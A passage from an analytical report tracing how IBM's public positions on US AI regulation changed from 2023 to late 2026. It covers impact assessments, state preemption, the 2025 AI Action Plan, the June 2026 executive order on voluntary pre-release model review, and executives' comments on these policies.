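The submission addressed many of the same topics as Montgomery's Senate testimony in May 2023 and her written answers that June. The table compares them demand by demand.

| Subject | Montgomery in 2023 | IBM in February 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules by use | Strictest rules for high-risk uses | The same | Stayed |
| Impact assessments | Mandatory for higher-risk uses | Voluntary | Softened |
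| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Mandatory for certain uses | Still a proposed requirement | Stayed |
| Disclosure by developers | Development, performance and training data | Training datasets | Narrowed |
| Third-party audits | Did not ask for them | Opposed making them mandatory | New as an explicit demand |
| Internal AI governance | An ethics official and an ethics board or similar, by law if necessary | Not mentioned | Dropped |
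| State AI laws | Federal preemption, in the June answers | Preemption as a near-term priority | Stayed, but more urgent |
| Export controls | Not among her demands | Hardware, but not weights | New |

IBM's basic principle had hardly changed. Montgomery had told the Senate that AI was like a wrench, with rules that depend on how it is used, and in 2025 she again wrote of AI as a tool, saying that "we do not regulate the underlying tools". But she left slightly more room for rules on models themselves. In 2023 she had called it "a serious error" to regulate AI apart from its applications. She now accepted that new approaches to foundation models "may be warranted at some point", although she thought untested rules were too risky for the present.

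The largest change concerned impact assessments. Under her 2023 proposal, a bank using AI to decide on loans would have had to assess the system for bias and attest that it had done so. The 2025 proposal made the assessment voluntary. IBM still wanted "transparency about such self-testing", but a company that ran no tests would have nothing to disclose. Discrimination law would still apply to the bank's decisions, so customers would keep some protection, but the bank would not have to check for bias before the system harmed anyone.

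IBM still supported some legal requirements. Montgomery's letter endorsed "light touch requirements" on transparency and documentation. Her detailed recommendations listed disclosure "requirements" in one passage but referred to "incentivizing" good records of training data in another, so it is unclear how much of this IBM wanted the law to compel.

Montgomery gave no reason for opposing mandatory outside audits. There is a reasonable case against them while auditors lack agreed methods, and NTIA itself had called for the government to standardise testing and auditing. The case for them is that a company assessing its own product has an interest in the result. Montgomery cited NTIA's report as support on open weights but didn't mention that it had recommended compulsory audits for some foundation models where appropriate. IBM's position doesn't quite contradict NTIA's, since IBM was writing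 mainly about high-risk uses and NTIA about powerful models, but IBM objected to audit mandates in general, which would cover both.

The most obvious explanation for IBM's softer position is the change in audience. In 2023 senators from both parties were asking companies how to regulate AI, and in 2025 a new administration was asking which burdens to remove. But the change looks smaller beside IBM's 2020 paper, in which Hagemann and Leclerc wanted companies to test their systems by following standards, without "cumbersome" new AI rules. On this point, IBM was returning to something like its earlier view after departing from it in the 2023 testimony.

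IBM's call for federal preemption, by contrast, became more urgent. In June 2023 it was one of seven measures that Montgomery supported. In 2025 she introduced the subject with "perhaps most importantly" and warned that state bills could "wreak havoc" on the American AI industry. Google also asked for federal preemption, Axios reported, and the lobbying group TechNet wanted a moratorium on state laws about the development of the most advanced models.

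Montgomery worried that some state measures could take effect as soon as 2026. Colorado's AI law, passed in 2024, was then due to start in February 2026. IBM's proposed definition of a "consequential decision", which would determine whether a use of AI is high-risk, closely follows the wording of that law. But Colorado's law required many companies that deploy high-risk systems to complete impact assessments, while a federal law along the lines IBM proposed would have made the assessments voluntary.

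## IBM's position under the Trump administration's later AI policies

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, almost five months after IBM submitted its proposals. Krishna praised the plan. In June 2026 he also praised a new executive order on AI and cybersecurity, the first since Biden's to deal directly with the most powerful models.

### The AI Action Plan

Krishna's comment appeared the next day in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan*, a collection of praise from companies and trade groups. He called the plan "bold and timely" and said it prioritised open innovation, strengthened American technological leadership and proposed "a supportive regulatory environment" for AI. He didn't mention guardrails, though he had asked Congress for "firm guardrails" in October 2023.

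The plan covered innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Trump signed three executive orders alongside it, according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). One promoted exports of American AI technology, one sped up permits for data centres, and one targeted "woke AI" in the federal government.

The plan offered something on each of the four priorities in IBM's February submission. The plan supported open-source development, and the export order fitted IBM's request for "AI diplomacy". On government use, Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, said the plan would make it easier for agencies to buy commercial AI.

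The plan did least for IBM's request that federal law override state AI laws, because only Congress could pass such a law. The advocacy group Alliance for the Future expected states with "clear, effective AI policies" to have a better chance of federal support. Such an incentive leaves state laws in force.

These matches don't show that IBM influenced the plan. The government had received more than 10,000 responses. Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, and a wholesalers' association made a similar claim.

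Like IBM, Aaron Levie of Box welcomed both presidents' policies, calling Biden's order "the gold standard" and Trump's plan "quite strong". NetChoice, which had opposed the 2023 order, described the difference between the two administrations as "night and day". Anthropic supported the plan but asked for attention to catastrophic risks and for strong export controls, while Krishna's published comment contained no such reservations.

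### State laws and existing law

The Senate had meanwhile rejected a simpler way of dealing with state laws. At the start of July 2025, it voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium, promoted by Senator Ted Cruz, that would have kept states from regulating AI for some years.

That October, Krishna told reporters in Washington that IBM had long advocated federal legislation and that he was "actually sorry" the moratorium had failed, according to Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*. The law IBM had requested in February would have had Congress replace the states' rules with federal rules for high-risk uses, whereas a moratorium alone would have blocked state rules without putting anything in their place.

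The reporters then asked which AI regulations the federal government should impose. Krishna didn't name any, and replied that anyone who tried "to purposefully misuse AI" could already be caught under laws on mail fraud, consumer abuse and consumer finance.

In 2023 he had argued that the law should hold both developers and deployers accountable, and he had suggested on CNBC that companies could be legally liable for what their models did. His later position could be consistent with those views, since existing law can also impose liability, as Montgomery had told senators.

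Krishna's answer in 2025 was narrower, however, because it was about deliberate misuse. Fraud laws generally require intent, but a company that carelessly releases a biased or dangerous system may intend no harm. In 2023, Krishna had specifically opposed protecting companies that failed to take reasonable care. Axios edited and condensed the 2025 interview, so he may have said more about careless companies than it printed. Judging by the published text, he had moved from asking Congress for new rules to defending existing ones.

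Trump tried another approach on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. IBM had borrowed wording from that law in its February submission.

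No IBM statement on the December order has turned up. The order had the same aim as IBM's campaign against a patchwork of state rules, but lawsuits can only remove state rules, not replace them with federal ones. A bipartisan draft bill that Pillsbury described in June 2026 was closer to IBM's request because it would have created a federal framework for AI and temporarily displaced certain state laws.

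### The order of June 2026

By spring 2026 the federal government was paying more attention to AI models themselves. In April, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit software flaws. This caused alarm in Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Officials were also examining models from companies such as Google and Microsoft for national security risks.

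Krishna discussed these reviews on Fox Business on 5 May, according to PYMNTS's *IBM CEO Calls for AI Regulation That Protects Innovation* (2026). He didn't object to them, but he wanted them to be fast. He said a judgment from officials "within a few days or a few weeks" would serve everybody well, but a "bloated bureaucracy" would hurt the United States in the AI race. Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground* quotes him as wanting neither too many regulations nor too few.

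Krishna also repeated IBM's usual argument that governments should regulate the uses of AI. He said banking regulators had not treated AI as a different technology and had continued to regulate what banks did with it, such as payments and customer service, and that healthcare and telecoms worked the same way. He nevertheless accepted security reviews, in which the government examines a model before anyone has put it to a particular use, although his argument doesn't explain why it should.

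Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had postponed an earlier version in May, and the final one shortened the voluntary review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). That brought it close to the "few weeks" Krishna had mentioned, though there is no evidence that he or IBM influenced the change.

The order gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for cooperation with AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes three things that a developer could then choose to do:

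- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The framework was also to protect developers' intellectual property and confidential information. Krishna had told CNBC in December 2023 that he worried rules on AI might expose companies' proprietary methods.

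The government would test models' abilities in cyberattack and defence to decide which ones were covered. Agencies had to develop a classified set of tests and a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models met that threshold, as A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* explains. The order gave no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It stated that nothing in the section on this framework authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

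The order also included instructions to protect the government's systems from AI-enabled threats and to work with companies on security, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Treasury was to lead work on a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity.

### Krishna's response

Krishna's written statement, dated the day of the signing, was about this defensive work. He said that IBM "applauds" the order and that securing AI and the open-source software that society depends on was essential to trust and to American leadership. He offered IBM's support for the federal effort and mentioned the company's own push to secure open-source software, which is a large business for IBM through its subsidiary Red Hat.

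He did not mention the review of new models, the part of the order that mattered most to developers. In October 2023, he had similarly praised the government's plans for its own systems without mentioning the reporting requirement for developers.

This time he addressed the subject a day later, on 3 June, at a summit in New York. The headline of Axios's *IBM CEO backs Trump's narrowed AI executive order* (2026) sums up his position, and a transcription site has published two passages from Axios's recording. The transcripts look automatic, so a few words may be wrong.

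In CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation*, Krishna said the order "kind of hits the Goldilock spot", with light regulation and no large bureaucracy to slow things down. He also wanted "light guardrails" that would let the government "intercede" when it had some evidence that something might be too dangerous.

This last remark went further than the order, which asked for access to models but gave the government no new power to stop a release. It was also notable because Krishna had rejected licensing in 2023. The two positions are compatible if he meant that a company may release a model without waiting for permission, unless the government finds a specific danger. But if officials can examine a model before its release and then intervene, the arrangement could differ little from licensing in practice. In these passages, Krishna didn't say what evidence officials should need to intervene.

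In the second passage, from CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI executive order*, Krishna said that the scheme was "not quite voluntary" because it was "really hard to say no" to the president. He added that federal purchasing budgets "have a lot of teeth". The government, he said, could tell a company that cooperation was voluntary, but that if it refused, "nobody in the federal government can acquire anything from you".

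He did not present this as a criticism, and had begun by calling the approach "the right one". But he was describing a penalty that does not appear in Morrison Foerster's account of the order's voluntary framework. His remark is evidence of how the head of a large government supplier expected the scheme to work, but it doesn't show that any agency had threatened to stop buying from a company.

IBM also had money at stake with the administration. CEOInterviews reports that a $1 billion government investment would help build a quantum computing chip factory that IBM was planning in Albany, New York. Krishna told Axios in 2025 that the most useful lesson about Washington he had learned from Gary Cohn, IBM's vice chairman and Trump's former chief economic adviser, was to "always engage". A company with that approach will probably find something to praise in most administrations' policies, so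 its praise alone is weak evidence of what it would have preferred.

### The 2023 and 2026 orders compared

Trump had revoked Biden's order as too burdensome. Both presidents wanted the government to know about the most capable models before their public release, but they took different approaches.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was it compulsory? | Yes, for developers above the threshold | No |
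| What triggered it? | Computing power used in training, under the interim rule | Results on classified cyber tests, as judged by the NSA's director |
| What was the role of federal purchasing? | Written practices for agencies, to become contract terms | None in the voluntary framework, though Krishna expected informal pressure |

Trump's 2026 order gave developers more freedom than Biden's because they could refuse its request for access to their models. But a developer that agreed would give the government more than Biden's order had required, which was reports on training plans, security and test results.

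The change of trigger from computing power to a test of whether a model can break into computer systems brought federal policy somewhat closer to IBM's view that rules should be based on risk. Computing power is only a rough sign of danger, which the test measures more directly. Biden's order had also included the ability to break into computer systems in its definition of a dual-use model, but its interim reporting rule used computing power because a company can calculate it in advance.

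A classified test fits another of IBM's principles, Montgomery's 2023 request for clear definitions of risk, less well than a published number of operations. A developer could check itself against the published number, but has to ask the government about a classified test. There are good reasons to keep the details of such tests secret, since they might help attackers or let developers train their models to the test, but the result is less predictable than IBM had wanted.

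Purchasing changed in a similar way. The purchasing rules Krishna praised in 2023 were to be written practices that suppliers could read before bidding, while the pressure he described in 2026 would depend on officials' discretion. That pressure would most affect companies that sell a lot to the government, including IBM, and would barely affect a developer with no federal customers.

Several of IBM's arguments fitted both orders. Neither order introduced licensing or stopped developers from publishing open-weight models, and both let companies like IBM work with agencies on security. IBM could also call both "risk-based", since each singled out models that might be especially dangerous.

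Neither order's treatment of advanced models was "precision regulation" in the strict sense, because both dealt with a model's properties before anyone had chosen a use for it. As in 2023, Krishna could support the new order with little downside, because it was unlikely to affect IBM's own models. The order relied on the cooperation of leading developers, which NPR named as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

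### IBM in late 2026

In September 2026, the debate turned to whether companies should slow AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for a coordinated slowdown, with outside evaluators working inside the leading laboratories. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk, among others, and opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. No IBM comment on these calls has been found.

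The nearest thing is comments Cohn made later that month. Scott (2026) reports in *AI Agents And Record Valuations Fuel Market Rally* that Cohn said 50 different sets of state rules would be "a disaster" and that the United States had to stay focused on winning the AI race against China. The comments suggest little enthusiasm for a slowdown, but in this short market report Scott doesn't connect them to Amodei's plan or say where Cohn made them.

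Cohn also said that the government should regulate AI's outcomes rather than AI itself, and that existing regulators in finance, pharmaceuticals and aviation could handle AI products in their own industries. This is close to precision regulation, but two of those industries have strict rules. Drug and aircraft makers need approval before they can sell their products, and in 2023 Paul Barrett cited both industries as models for stricter AI rules. Cohn was talking about AI within regulated products, so he wasn't asking for approval of general models. His approach therefore leaves the problem behind the June order unsolved, because a model that can break into computer systems may not fall under any one industry's regulator.

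Cohn said he would prefer not to let Nvidia sell its most powerful chips to China. IBM's February 2025 submission had also supported export limits on hardware.

On 29 September Trump and several technology executives announced a voluntary safety agreement at the White House. The companies promised to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems behaved as intended, and to keep their AI tools from breaking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That report lists executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia at the meeting, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds xAI. Neither mentions IBM, which had signed the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023.

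The agreement was aimed at companies building the most advanced models, so IBM's absence from these accounts doesn't mean that it refused to sign. Voluntary audits wouldn't conflict with IBM's position, because in 2025 it opposed only compulsory ones. But Open Magazine reported that the administration was considering giving the agreement legal force, which could make the audits compulsory.

Krishna spoke about regulation again in New Delhi on 16 November, praising the Indian government for taking care not to over-regulate AI (IANS, *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage*, 2026). He said Europe was "the only place where they regulate so hard that innovation becomes hard", and that over-regulation there had left "no ecosystem at all".

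Krishna didn't say which European rules he meant. The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, puts many of its heaviest duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, two of Montgomery's examples in 2023. But the Act goes well beyond IBM's proposals, with detailed obligations and separate rules for general-purpose models, so Krishna could object to it and still favour regulation by risk. In the interview he warned only of too much regulation, whereas in May he had also warned of too little.
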